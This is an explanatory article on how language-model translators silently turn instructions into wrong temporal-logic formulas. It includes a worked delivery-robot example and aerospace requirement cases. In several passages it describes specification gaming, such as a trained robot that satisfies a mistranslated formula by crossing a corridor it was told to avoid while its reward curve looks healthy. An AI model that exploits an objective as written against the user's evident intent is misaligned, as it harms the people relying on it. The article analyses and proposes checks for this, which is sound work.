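# When a mistranslated formula becomes the objective: silent errors between instruction, specification and behaviour

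## How an instruction becomes a formula and the formula an objective

A formal specification describes what a system should do in a language with a fixed grammar and an exact meaning. Engineers have long used such specifications to check hardware and software, and roboticists use them to plan movement. One of the most common languages is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying programs. An LTL formula constrains how a system may behave over time. It can require, for instance, that a lift never moves with its doors open, or that every request eventually gets an answer. Because the formula's meaning is exact, software can compute a plan that satisfies it, or prove that an existing system does.

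Most people who give instructions to machines cannot write such formulas, so developers have built translators, which are programs that turn an instruction in ordinary words into a formula. These programs are now usually language models. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) lists translators that run on models ranging from Codex, OpenAI's early code model, to GPT-5, Claude Opus and Gemini. The translator's output is called the produced formula. It may be well-formed, meaning that it obeys the grammar of the logic and every tool accepts it, and still differ in meaning from what the user wanted. If it does differ and no tool reports a fault, the result is a silent misspecification.

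Errors of this kind are common. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) calls them "silent failures" and found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly when given no examples. Syntax errors are a small part of the problem. The failed translations in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) included two syntax errors, compared with 23 cases in which the formula could be true while the system violated the requirement.

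### States, labels and operators

Schön and colleagues use the instruction "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2". To express it in LTL, a designer first chooses atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false in each state. This instruction needs only *street* (the robot is in street 5) and *lot* (the robot is in parking lot 2). A labelling function, which may be a few lines of code or a trained vision model, determines which propositions are true in each state. As the robot moves, the labelling function turns its path into a sequence of labels, and the formula is true or false of that sequence. A formula can refer only to the chosen propositions, so if nobody has defined one for wet paint, no formula can require the robot to avoid it.

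LTL combines atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if-then), and adds operators for time:

- G, always: "The front door is always locked" becomes G *locked*.
- F, eventually: "The traffic light will be green at some point" becomes F *green*.
- X, next: with one state per day, "It will rain tomorrow" becomes X *rain*.
- U, until, also known as strong until: "You get no cookie until your homework is done, and it will get done" becomes ¬*cookie* U *homework*.
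- W, weak until: "You get no cookie unless your homework is done first" becomes ¬*cookie* W *homework*.

In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) use the rule "no cookie until your homework is done" to teach LTL. The rule shows why the last two operators, U and W, need separate symbols. By definition, φ U ψ holds if ψ is true at some moment, now or later, and φ is true at every moment before it. ψ must therefore be true eventually, so a child who never does the homework violates ¬*cookie* U *homework*, even if they eat no cookies. Weak until drops this requirement. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) states that φ W ψ is equivalent to (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, so it also holds if φ stays true for ever. Under W, a child who eats no cookies and never does the homework has kept the rule. The English sentence fits both formulas, so a translator has to pick one.

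People also get this wrong. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested students and researchers on LTL over two years. When asked to explain formulas in English, half of the 57 students in one round, nine of the eleven in a later round and two of the 29 researchers confused strong until with weak until. Participants did worse at writing formulas from English than at reading them, and 47 per cent of the students' answers and 28 per cent of the researchers' were wrong. Some answers that differed from the expected one were defensible. For example, when asked to formalise "Blue will turn on" for a panel of lights, several participants wrote that the blue light is off now and eventually on. The expected answer was F *blue*, which is already true if the light is on at the start.

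When operators are nested, the consequences of a small choice become hard to see. G(*request* → F *answer*) means that an answer eventually follows every request. G F *street* means that the robot returns to street 5 again and again, or stays there. Schön and colleagues translate another instruction, which bans the robot from the car park "until you reach house 4" each time it is in street 5, as G(*street* → (¬*lot* U *house*)). Because the until operator U is strong, a robot that passes through street 5 even once must eventually reach house 4, which the instruction arguably does not require.

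LTL in its original form describes infinite sequences, in which a robot that stops repeats its last state forever. Plans and test runs end, so there is also a finite version of the logic, but its operators need some care. *LeanLTL* (2025), for example, has two kinds of "next". At the last state of a run, where no next state exists, one is false and the other is true.

### What planners, learners and checkers do with a formula

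A planner takes a formula and a model of the system and searches for a run that satisfies the formula. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) describe the standard method in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*. Software first converts the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads a sequence of labels and accepts it if the machine can pass through accepting states infinitely often. It then combines this automaton with a graph of the robot's possible moves, so that each node of the product represents where the robot is and how far the task has advanced. Next, it searches the product for a path into a cycle that contains an accepting state. The robot's moves along that path are the plan, and if there is no such path, no plan satisfies the formula. Where the environment can interfere, the search becomes a game, and the software must find a strategy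 that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does.

A reinforcement learner is a program that improves by trial and error from numerical rewards, usually starting without a model of its environment. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Hau and Abate (2026) run an automaton for the formula in step with the environment and derive the reward from the automaton's state. The learner searches for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) translates satisfying the formula into reaching accepting states infinitely often in the product of environment and automaton. Hau and Abate's algorithm also detects parts of the automaton from which acceptance is impossible, and assigns a value of zero to any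 simulated run that enters one. Success and certain failure are therefore both defined by the automaton, which is built from the formula alone. Reward machines, which are finite automata that give rewards on their transitions as a task advances, work on a similar principle.

A model checker takes a finished system and tests whether every one of its runs satisfies the formula. The usual method is to build an automaton for the negated formula and look for a run of the system that this automaton accepts. Such a run is a counterexample that the engineer can study. If there is none, the checker reports that the property holds. A runtime monitor checks only the actions an agent proposes, one by one as they are proposed. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) note that a monitor with a flawed specification blocks whatever that specification defines as unsafe, which may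 differ from what is actually unsafe.

None of these programs takes the original sentence as an input; only the translator does. As Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, if the formula is wrong, "the downstream planner will faithfully optimize for the wrong task". The mathematical guarantees all remain valid, but they apply to the formula the translator produced.

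### The intended formula and the produced formula

A formula can be compared with a user's wish if both are treated as sets. Schön and colleagues define the language of a formula as the set of all sequences that satisfy it, and two formulas are equivalent if their languages are equal. The user's wish is then the set of behaviours the user would accept. The intended formula, which usually nobody has written down, admits exactly those behaviours.

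Suppose the intended formula for the robot in the running example is F *street* ∧ G ¬*lot*. A produced formula can relate to it in five ways.

| Relation | The two sets | A produced formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Identical | ¬F *lot* ∧ F *street* | Different symbols, same behaviours |
| Too weak | Produced set contains the intended set and more | F *street* | Admits routes through the car park |
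| Too strong | Produced set is only a part of the intended set | G F *street* ∧ G ¬*lot* | Excludes one visit followed by a return home |
| Overlapping | Some behaviours in common, others on each side | G F *street* | Admits routes through the car park and excludes a single visit |
| Disjoint | Nothing in common | F *lot* ∧ G ¬*street* | The places are swapped, so every admitted run is wrong |

The first row is a reason not to judge a translation by its resemblance to a reference answer. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), which deals with a relative of LTL for continuous signals, also rejects exact symbol matching as a test, because formulas with different structures can have the same meaning. In the last row, by contrast, the swapped formula has the same operators as the intended one, in the same order, but shares no behaviour with it.

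Program verification has its own names for these relations. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a specification sound if it admits only intended behaviour and complete if it admits all intended behaviour. A specification that is too weak is therefore complete but unsound, and one that is too strong is sound but incomplete. Their example is a program that should return the last position at which a list of numbers goes down, or −1 if the list never does. One specification that a language model wrote for this task is too weak because it accepts every right answer but also accepts −1 for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, where the right answer is 1. A specification that always requires a position is too strong because it rejects −1 for lists that only rise.

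Comparing two written formulas is a solved problem. The web interface for Spot, a software library for temporal logic, can do it, and Duret-Lutz explains that it also shows sequences that satisfy one formula but not the other. The hard part is getting the second formula to compare against. Dai and colleagues point out that software cannot check whether a formula is equivalent to an informal request, because only the user knows which behaviours the request was meant to cover.

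One could object that even the user often does not know exactly what they intend. A parent who announces the cookie rule may never have considered the child who does no homework and wants no cookies. *Feedback Makes Perfect* acknowledges that a requirement may leave out something a complete formula needs, such as the condition that triggers a rule, and that the translator then fills the gap with an assumption. In such cases the boundary of the intended set is unclear. This weakens the claim that every translation is simply right or wrong, but it has little bearing on the cases that matter most here, where the intent is clear, as when a user says "never enter parking lot 2" and the robot drives through it.

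### The condition for harm

A formula with the wrong meaning may never cause harm. Harm occurs when the system, in its actual environment, behaves in a way that the produced formula allows but the intended formula rules out. If P is the set of behaviours the produced formula allows, I the set the intended formula allows, and R the set of runs the system actually goes through, this means that at least one run in R is in P but not in I.

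Suppose the translator drops the requirement to avoid the car park and produces only F *street*, and the planner returns the shortest route. If the shortest route to street 5 avoids the car park anyway, the robot does what the user asked and the missing clause goes unnoticed. If roadworks then close a junction and the shortest route now crosses the car park, the same planner and formula send the robot across it. A successful trial is therefore rather weak evidence that the formula is right, because it shows that one run lay inside the intended set, even though the formula did not require it to.

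A model checker doesn't move anything, so the damage takes a different form. The checker passes a system that has a run in P but outside I, and somebody decides to rely on that result. Dantas and colleagues treat this as a problem of false assurance and trace it to translators whose output is nearly always valid in form but much less often correct in meaning.

A formula that is too strong cannot meet the condition, because every behaviour in P is also in I. Instead, a planner may report that no plan exists, a learner may get no reward for doing the task properly, or a checker may raise an alarm over a correct system. Kim and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a translator turns several safety rules into rigid formulas that contradict one another, so the solver finds no solution. These failures are annoying, but somebody is likely to notice them.

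Specifications for robots often have the form "if the environment behaves in such a way, then the robot achieves its goals". Tumova and colleagues describe a widely used fragment of LTL with this form. An error that makes the assumption (the if-part) too strong makes the whole formula too weak. If the user meant that the doors open again and again (G F *open*) and the translator wrote that they are always open (G *open*), the assumption becomes false as soon as one door closes. The specification is then satisfied whatever the robot does, so a controller may stop there.

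### What routine checks can establish

Before running a planner or a checker, engineers can test a formula for some general defects. One is unsatisfiability, which standard software detects. A formula is unsatisfiable if no sequence of states satisfies it. For example, G *lot* ∧ F ¬*lot* is unsatisfiable because the robot cannot always be in the car park and also be outside it at some time. An unsatisfiable formula rules out every sequence, so it is, strictly speaking, both too strong and disjoint from any intention.

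Realizability is stricter than satisfiability. A specification is realizable if some controller can satisfy it whatever the environment does within the stated assumptions. F *green* is satisfiable because traffic lights do turn green, but a robot that doesn't control the light can't guarantee it. Adding the assumption that the light turns green again and again makes the specification realizable.

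A system satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula makes no difference to the result, so vacuity depends on both the formula and the system. The standard case is an if-then rule whose condition never occurs. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) uses the requirement that an acknowledgement follows every request, which any system that never produces a request satisfies. The paper defines a formula as vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula would leave the verdict unchanged.

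These checks are useful, but the swapped formula F *lot* ∧ G ¬*street* passes all of them. Some sequence satisfies it. A robot that controls its own movements can carry it out on any map with a route to the car park that avoids street 5. Each of its parts matters, because replacing *lot* or *street* can change the verdict. The checks detect defects that a formula has by itself or in combination with a system, and this formula has none because it is a sound specification of a different task from the one in the instruction.

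### Two neighbouring failures

A learner can also fail when the formula is correct. According to Hau and Abate, LTL tasks often give a positive reward only after the learner has satisfied the whole formula, effectively at the end of an episode. Methods that learn only from this reward can perform poorly because they rarely encounter it. A robot that never reaches street 5 may therefore have a correct specification but too little training.

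The two failures can look alike from outside, but checking the run against the produced formula distinguishes them. If the run violates that formula, the learner has failed at the task it was given. If the run satisfies the formula and the user is still unhappy, the fault lies in the formula, or in the labelling function if it reports street 5 where there is none. More training may well fix a learner that fails to meet a correct formula, but if the formula is wrong, it only raises the probability of satisfying the wrong formula. If no run can satisfy both that formula and the intended one, every such increase leaves the user worse off.

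The other related concept is specification gaming, AI safety researchers' term for behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without bringing about what its designer wanted. Silent misspecification can cause it. Kim and colleagues describe how this happens in robots: if the translation misses a safety condition, the planner can satisfy the narrow constraint it received and still violate what the user meant by safe. In the best-known cases of specification gaming, a person wrote the objective and a learner found an unforeseen exploit after a long search. A mistranslated formula can often cause the problem without an ingenious exploit. If the ban on the car park is missing, an ordinary shortest-path search can produce a route through it. The user who gave the instruction also did not write the objective, may never have seen it, and in many cases could not have read it.

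## A worked example: one delivery instruction, four wrong formulas

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, built software that turns an instruction to a small wheeled robot into an LTL formula and the formula into a controller. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48.37 per cent of the instructions correctly. The software found a controller for 97.27 per cent of the correct formulas it could handle, and every one of those controllers satisfied its formula. They did not study the incorrect formulas further and left their effect on controllers to future work.

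This example shows what such formulas can do. Its building, routes and numbers are invented, and it is small enough that a reader can check every result by hand.

### The building and the payoff

A delivery robot receives the instruction "Go to the depot, and do not enter the corridor until you have clearance from the desk." Three atomic propositions describe its situation: *d* (the robot is at the depot), *c* (it is in the corridor) and *k* (it has clearance from the desk). *k* becomes true when the robot reports to the desk and stays true afterwards. A fourth proposition, *k2*, means that the robot has clearance from the building's second desk, which belongs to another department and whose clearance doesn't count.

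The intended formula is F *d* ∧ (¬*c* W *k*). Its second half is a standard form. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of common requirements and their formulas, translates "S precedes P" as ¬P W S. The catalogue also rewrites p W q as F ¬p → (p U q). Here, that means that if the robot ever enters the corridor, it must first have stayed out until it had clearance. A robot that never uses the corridor doesn't need to visit the desk. A user who wanted the visit regardless would need the strong until, U.

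Because clearance lasts, the second half can also take the form G(*c* → *k*), meaning that whenever the robot is in the corridor, it has clearance. The two versions agree on every run the robot can produce.

An episode ends when the robot reaches the depot. The robot receives a reward of 0.95ⁿ if its run of n steps satisfies the formula, and 0 otherwise. This is a discounted version of a common construction. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) describes how to convert a formula for finite runs into an automaton that gives a reward of 1 in its accepting states and 0 elsewhere. The factor 0.95 makes faster success worth more, and any other factor between 0 and 1 would rank the routes in the same order.

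The robot starts in a place where none of the propositions is true, and it has four routes:

- Direct: straight through the corridor without visiting a desk, 4 steps, worth 0.815.
- Other desk: to the wrong desk, then through the corridor, 6 steps, worth 0.735.
- Right desk: to the right desk, then through the corridor, 10 steps, worth 0.599.
- Detour: around the corridor and past neither desk, 14 steps, worth 0.488.

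Under the intended formula, the first two routes earn nothing because the robot enters the corridor without clearance from the right desk. The other two routes satisfy the formula, and the right-desk route is the shorter of them. With the correct formula, a robot controlled by a planner or a fully trained learner therefore reports to the right desk, goes through the corridor and earns 0.599.

### Four ways to get it wrong

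Suppose the translator aims for G(*c* → *k*) but drops the G, producing F *d* ∧ (*c* → *k*). An LTL formula without a temporal operator applies only to the first state. The robot is not in the corridor in that state, so the if-then rule is true and is never checked again. Progression, which Bacchiani (2026) uses in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* to evaluate formulas during training, shows this. After each state, the software rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run still has to fulfil. After the first state, F *d* ∧ (*c* → *k*) becomes F *d*. The intended formula stays the same until the robot either gets clearance, which reduces it to F *d*, or enters the corridor without clearance, which makes it false. With the G missing, all four routes satisfy the formula, and the robot takes the direct one.

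In the surveys by Greenman and colleagues, a missing G was the most common error people made when writing formulas from English, and every question in every round had at least one answer with this error. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* reports that 18 of 450 formulas from six language models also lacked an expected temporal operator.

The second wrong formula, F *d* ∧ G ¬*c*, requires the robot to go to the depot and never enter the corridor. It keeps the user's prohibition but omits the exception. In the catalogue's terms, the translator used the absence pattern instead of the precedence pattern. Only the detour satisfies this formula, so the robot does nothing the user forbade but walks four steps further than necessary.

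In the third formula, the translator swaps the two arguments of the weak until and produces F *d* ∧ (¬*k* W *c*). This forbids the robot to get clearance until it has been in the corridor. The right-desk route fails because it does things in the correct order, and the direct route succeeds because the robot never gets clearance. This kind of mistake is easier to make in a real requirement. One of the requirements in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* allows a manual override except under two named conditions. The models often wrote the if-then rule in the wrong direction, so that the formula required the override to be available when neither condition held and placed no limit on it when one did. On average, 17 per cent of first attempts at this requirement were correct.

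The last formula, F *d* ∧ (¬*c* W *k2*), has the right structure but the wrong desk. The robot visits the other department, collects a clearance that doesn't count, and enters the corridor, for a return of 0.735.

Errors of this last kind are frequent. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes working out a sentence's logical structure from grounding, which means attaching its phrases to the right conditions in a particular world. A small model trained for the task got the structure of every sentence right in three simulated worlds. When it was combined with the best available components for the remaining steps, including grounding, the share of correct formulas fell to between 46 and 60 per cent. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) also reports that general-purpose models fail mainly by writing valid formulas with wrong or invented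 proposition names.

Both papers tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, but newer models still have difficulty. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48 per cent of sentences correctly when the propositions were coloured regions on a robot's map, and 68 to 69 per cent when Bayat and colleagues used neutral placeholders instead. They attribute the difference to the extra work of grounding and of interpreting the robot's actions.

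| Formula | Relation to the intended formula | Routes that satisfy it | Best route | Return | Intent violated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended: F *d* ∧ (¬*c* W *k*) | Identical | Right desk, detour | Right desk | 0.599 | No |
| Missing G: F *d* ∧ (*c* → *k*) | Too weak | All four | Direct | 0.815 | Yes |
| Total ban: F *d* ∧ G ¬*c* | Too strong | Detour | Detour | 0.488 | No |
| Swapped arguments: F *d* ∧ (¬*k* W *c*) | Overlapping | Direct, other desk, detour | Direct | 0.815 | Yes |
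| Wrong desk: F *d* ∧ (¬*c* W *k2*) | Overlapping | Other desk, detour | Other desk | 0.735 | Yes |

The detour satisfies all five formulas. If it took three steps instead of fourteen, the robot would choose it every time and none of the four errors would do any harm.

### Why the reward curve gives no warning

Developers usually follow training by plotting the average return per episode. A curve that climbs and levels off suggests that the learner has mastered its task. In this example, three of the four wrong formulas lead to a higher plateau than the right one, but the robots trained on them would earn zero under the intended formula. The total ban is the only wrong formula with a disappointing return, and also the only one that keeps the robot within the user's instructions. A developer who tried all five formulas and kept the one with the highest return would get a robot that walks straight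 through the corridor.

On any map, a formula that is too weak has an optimal return at least as high as the correct formula's, because the best intended run still satisfies it. An overlapping formula can have a higher or lower optimal return, depending on whether the routes it wrongly admits are shorter than the ones it wrongly excludes.

The developer also has nothing to compare the plateau with. A return of 0.815 is suspicious only to someone who knows it should be 0.599, and calculating the correct value requires the intended formula, which nobody has written down. The success rate doesn't help either, because after training every robot in the table satisfies its own formula in every episode.

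Without the discount, the curves are even less informative, because every satisfying run has a return of exactly 1 and all five formulas lead to the same plateau. Bacchiani proves that if some policy is certain to satisfy the stronger of two formulas, it is also optimal for the weaker one. (Bacchiani uses this to show that weakening a clause and retraining is a poor test of whether the clause influenced the learner.) Applied to the missing G, the theorem means that the right-desk route is optimal for the wrong formula too, tied with the other three. One training run might then produce a robot that reports to the right desk and the next a robot that doesn't, with identical returns. Discounting, a pressure towards speed that most developers would consider harmless, makes the violation certain by breaking the tie in favour of the shortcut.

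### What the standard checks find

All five formulas are well-formed and satisfiable. *ViTL* (2026) describes a robot navigation system with a typical satisfiability check. The system converts a command into an automaton and, before the robot moves, rejects the command as contradictory if no path through the automaton leads to an accepting state. All five formulas would pass this check. They are also realizable in this building. Nothing interferes with the robot's movements, so a formula is realizable if at least one route satisfies it, and the detour satisfies all five.

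If the detour is blocked, F *d* ∧ G ¬*c* is still satisfiable by itself, but no remaining route satisfies it. The planner would find no plan, and whoever looked into it would discover the lost exception. The planner's preferred routes for the other three wrong formulas don't use the detour, so they would not change.

To test a single run for vacuity, Bacchiani replaces one part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. If the run still satisfies the altered formula, that part contributed nothing.

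For the intended formula and the right-desk route, the test replaces *k* with "false". The condition ¬*c* W false holds only if the robot never enters the corridor. The robot does enter, so the run fails, which shows that clearance mattered. For the formula with the missing G and the direct route, the same replacement turns *c* → *k* into a requirement that the robot not start in the corridor. The run still passes, so the test flags *k* as having no effect on the result. For the formula with swapped arguments, replacing *c* with "false" gives a requirement never to get clearance. The robot on the direct route never gets it, so the run passes and the test flags *c*. The test flags nothing in the total ban, because the detour's result depends on every part of that formula. It also flags nothing in the wrong-desk formula, because replacing *k2* with "false" would make the robot's walk through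 the corridor a violation.

| Formula | Satisfiable | Some route satisfies it | Some route satisfies it with the detour blocked | Vacuity test on the best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Missing G | Yes | Yes | Yes | Flags *k* |
| Total ban | Yes | Yes | No | Passes |
| Swapped arguments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Flags *c* |
| Wrong desk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |

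The vacuity test can also flag a correct formula. Suppose the right desk closes for the day. Under the intended formula, the robot takes the detour, as the user would want. But the detour would satisfy the formula even if clearance were impossible, so the test flags *k* here too.

Bacchiani found the same pattern in trained policies. In one experiment, a simulated agent crosses a frozen lake and must visit a reset square if it ever steps on an activation square. Two safe paths reach the goal in eight moves and earn the same return. One passes through both squares, and the other avoids the activation square, so the reset clause plays no part in that run. In a taxi simulation, every learned policy avoided the situation that a maintenance rule covered. None of these policies broke its rule. When a clause is flagged as having played no part in a run, the formula may be faulty, or the robot may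 have had no occasion to use the clause.

Bacchiani recommends adding test scenarios that force the rule's condition to occur. In the delivery building, this means blocking the detour so that the robot has to use the corridor. The robot then goes to the desk first if the formula is correct, but walks past it if the G is missing or the arguments are swapped. An observer who knows the instruction can see that something is wrong.

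An observer may still miss the wrong desk, because the robot visits a desk and then enters the corridor, as it should. Finding this error requires information about the user's intent that the formula doesn't contain, which an example run can supply. English and colleagues provide one run that should satisfy each formula in their benchmark and one that should violate it. If the user approves the right-desk route and rejects the direct one, each of the four wrong formulas misclassifies at least one of them. The wrong-desk error shows up because the approved route violates that formula. But if the user instead approves the detour and still rejects the direct route, the two examples reveal only the missing G and the swapped arguments.

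### A test building that hides the error

Suppose the developers test the robot in another building, where the right desk stands at the entrance to the corridor and everyone who goes in has to pass it. The direct route still takes four steps, but the robot now gets clearance on the way. It takes this route and earns 0.815 with either the intended formula or the one missing the G, and in both cases it does exactly what the user asked.

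The remaining errors do no harm in this building either. When the formula names the wrong desk, the robot stops at the other department, passes the right desk at the entrance and arrives after six steps. With the total ban or the swapped arguments, it takes the 14-step detour. These odd routes might make a developer curious. The missing G produces no odd behaviour, so it is the error most likely to go unnoticed in the test.

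No formula could have caused a violation here, because the building's layout prevents one. Bacchiani calls such cases invariance and advises engineers not to credit the learner with behaviour that the environment guarantees. In the experiments, an office simulation had a clause against stepping on decorations, but the map offered a free way around them, so every learner avoided them whatever its reward.

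The company then installs the robot in the first building, with the same formula and a new map. The planner computes a new route, and the robot enters the corridor without clearance. Its return is 0.815, the same as in testing. With the correct formula, the return would have fallen from 0.815 to 0.599, because the robot would now have to make a detour to the desk. Anyone monitoring returns across sites would see steady performance from the faulty robot and an apparent decline in the correct one.

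*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for handwritten rewards. In its simulated world, a designer wants a robot to reach a target while preferring dirt paths to grass. The designer tests the reward on a map without lava and so never includes a penalty for it. On a new map with lava, a robot that takes this reward literally drives straight through it. The paper proposes treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpreting it in light of the environment it was designed for. Two rewards that lead to similar behaviour in that environment count as equally likely, and the robot plans cautiously where they differ.

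A delivery robot built on this principle would detect that F *d* ∧ (*c* → *k*) and F *d* ∧ (¬*c* W *k*) could not be told apart in the test building. In the new building it would choose the right-desk route, the shortest that satisfies both formulas. This works only if the correct formula is among the candidates the robot considers, and somebody has to generate those candidates.

The vacuity test can catch the missing G with less effort, and it works in the test building, before any harm occurs. The intended formula and the faulty one lead to the same run there, but making clearance impossible would rule out that run only under the intended formula. Under the faulty one it changes nothing, so the test flags *k*. The innocent explanation for the detour doesn't apply to this flag, because the robot did enter the corridor, which is the situation the rule covers, and the requirement for clearance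 still made no difference.

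## Aerospace requirements: formulas with missing time operators

The delivery robot's formulas were invented, but researchers have recorded similar errors in translations of real requirements. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, the December 2025 paper that introduced the translator Req2LTL, discusses two requirements for inertial navigation, in which a craft works out its position and orientation from its own motion sensors. For each requirement, the paper gives GPT-4o's formula and a reference formula written by experts. GPT-4o's formulas are both well-formed, but they differ from the experts' formulas and err in opposite directions.

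### A missing "eventually"

Under the first requirement, "the output will be set to" one of four kinds of navigation computation whenever the craft is in a mode called inertial navigation valid. Let *valid* stand for this mode and *set* for an output with one of the four values. GPT-4o produced G(*valid* → *set*). The reference is G(*valid* → F *set*). (The paper puts a separate F in front of each of the four options, which comes to the same thing.)

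GPT-4o's formula is too strong. Suppose valid mode begins in cycle 1 but the computer doesn't select the high-altitude computation until cycle 3. The reference holds because the required output follows, but GPT-4o's formula fails in cycle 1 because the output has none of the four values yet. Any run that satisfies GPT-4o's formula also satisfies the reference, because an output that is right in every valid cycle is also right "now or later" in each of those cycles.

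A model checker using this formula would reject a system that takes two cycles to choose, although the reference allows the delay. This false alarm comes with a counterexample that shows the late output, so an engineer can ask whether the delay matters. A controller built from the same formula would choose a computation in the cycle in which the mode begins, which also satisfies the reference. If the hardware can't work that fast, the synthesis software reports that no controller exists.

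The reference has its own weakness, because F sets no deadline. A craft that chooses a computation an hour later satisfies it, even if valid mode has ended by then. No finite log can violate the reference, because the output might still arrive after the log ends, so a runtime monitor based on it could never raise an alarm. The paper defends F on the ground that the system may need a finite time to decide, but that justifies only some delay, not the unlimited delay that F allows. A formula such as G(*valid* → (*set* ∨ X *set* ∨ X X *set*)), which allows two cycles, would probably be closer to what a navigation engineer wants.

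The English sentence contains no word for delay. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar case in *LTLGUARD*: "every request is followed by a grant". The grant could come in the same step, in the next step or at any later time, and the right formula depends on assumptions that the sentence does not state.

### An "unless" that becomes a condition

The second requirement covers a craft that computes its angles from two inertial navigation modules. The attitude angle must be a weighted average of the two modules' angles (60 per cent first, 40 per cent second) "unless" the craft switches to a single module or "GPS signal is restored". Here, *dual* means that both modules are in use, *avg* that the angle is the weighted average, and *exit* that the craft has switched to a single module or the GPS signal is back.

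- GPT-4o: G((*dual* ∧ ¬*exit*) → *avg*)
- Reference: G(*dual* → (*avg* U *exit*))

GPT-4o turned the "unless" clause into one more condition of the if-then rule. Its formula applies to each cycle separately. If the craft is in dual mode and no exit condition holds, the angle must equal the average in that same cycle. Under the reference formula, whenever the craft is in dual mode, the angle must equal the average from that cycle until an exit condition occurs, even if the craft leaves dual mode first.

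Every run that satisfies the reference also satisfies GPT-4o's formula. In a cycle with *dual* and without *exit*, the reference requires *avg* U *exit*. Since *exit* is still false, *avg* has to be true, which is all that GPT-4o's formula asks. The converse fails, as this run shows:

| Cycle | *dual* | *exit* | *avg* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No |
| 3 and after | No | Yes | No |

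Dual mode ends in cycle 2 although neither exit condition holds, perhaps because the navigation computer restarts, and the averaging stops. GPT-4o's formula accepts this run because it requires nothing outside dual mode. The reference rejects the run because the averaging that began in cycle 1 should have continued until cycle 3. GPT-4o's formula is therefore too weak relative to the reference. A checker using it would pass a system with this run, and if the reference is right, the engineers would be falsely assured. They would get no counterexample, so they would have no reason to look at the formula again.

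### Testing the reference

The reference formula is doubtful because it uses the strong until, which requires an exit condition to occur at some point. Suppose a craft stays in dual mode for its whole mission, averages the two angles correctly in every cycle, and never regains the GPS signal. It has met the requirement by any ordinary reading of "unless", but it violates the reference formula, so a checker would reject it. If a controller built from the formula could choose the mode, it would eventually have to switch to a single module just to satisfy the formula.

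"Unless" normally doesn't imply that the exception will occur, so the weak until fits better: G(*dual* → (*avg* W *exit*)). Greenman and colleagues' surveys found that people confuse the same two operators. The notation was also available, since one of the textbook examples in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* writes the weak until as (*c* U *a*) ∨ G *c*. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) describe in *NeuroSTAR* a generated formula for a Virginia traffic law that requires a driver to stay in place until another vehicle has passed. The formula writes the weak until in the same form, and they count this as one of its strengths.

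GPT-4o's formula is very close to this weak version. The two agree on every run in which dual mode persists until an exit condition holds, meaning that a cycle with *dual* and without *exit* is always followed by another cycle with *dual*. If an exit condition already holds in a dual-mode cycle, neither formula requires anything there. Otherwise GPT-4o's formula requires the average in that cycle, and the next cycle is also in dual mode, so the same argument applies to it. The average therefore continues until an exit condition occurs, or for ever if none does, which is the definition of *avg* W *exit*. Conversely, if *avg* W *exit* holds in a cycle without an exit condition, *avg* must be true in that cycle, as GPT-4o's formula requires.

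The dispute therefore depends on whether the craft's dual mode can end in some third way, which the requirement doesn't state. If it can't, GPT-4o's formula correctly translates the weak reading, and the strong reference departs from the text. If it can, as in the table, the weak version and the reference both require a weighted average of two modules after the craft has stopped using both of them, which perhaps nobody wants.

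Both formulas may also share a fault that comparing them can't reveal. "GPS signal is restored" could describe a moment or a lasting condition. If the labelling function makes it true for only one cycle, and the craft is still in dual mode in the next, both formulas require the averaging to resume even though the GPS signal has returned.

### How often translations fail

The Req2LTL study measured how common such errors are using 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. One system turns the craft or its solar panels towards the Sun, and the other controls thrusters and fuel flow. The requirements averaged 43.7 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 15.3 in academic test sets, and 63 per cent had at least two layers of nested logic, compared with 10 per cent in the test sets. Two people from a team of aerospace engineers and verification researchers independently translated each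 requirement, the team discussed disagreements, and a senior engineer reviewed the results.

GPT-4o translated 49 of these requirements correctly. It produced 100 valid formulas (89.3 per cent), so about half of the formulas that a tool would have accepted were wrong. The model identified 98.5 per cent of the atomic propositions, the facts a requirement is about, but made mistakes when combining them. Misread timing and lost nesting each made up nearly half of its errors.

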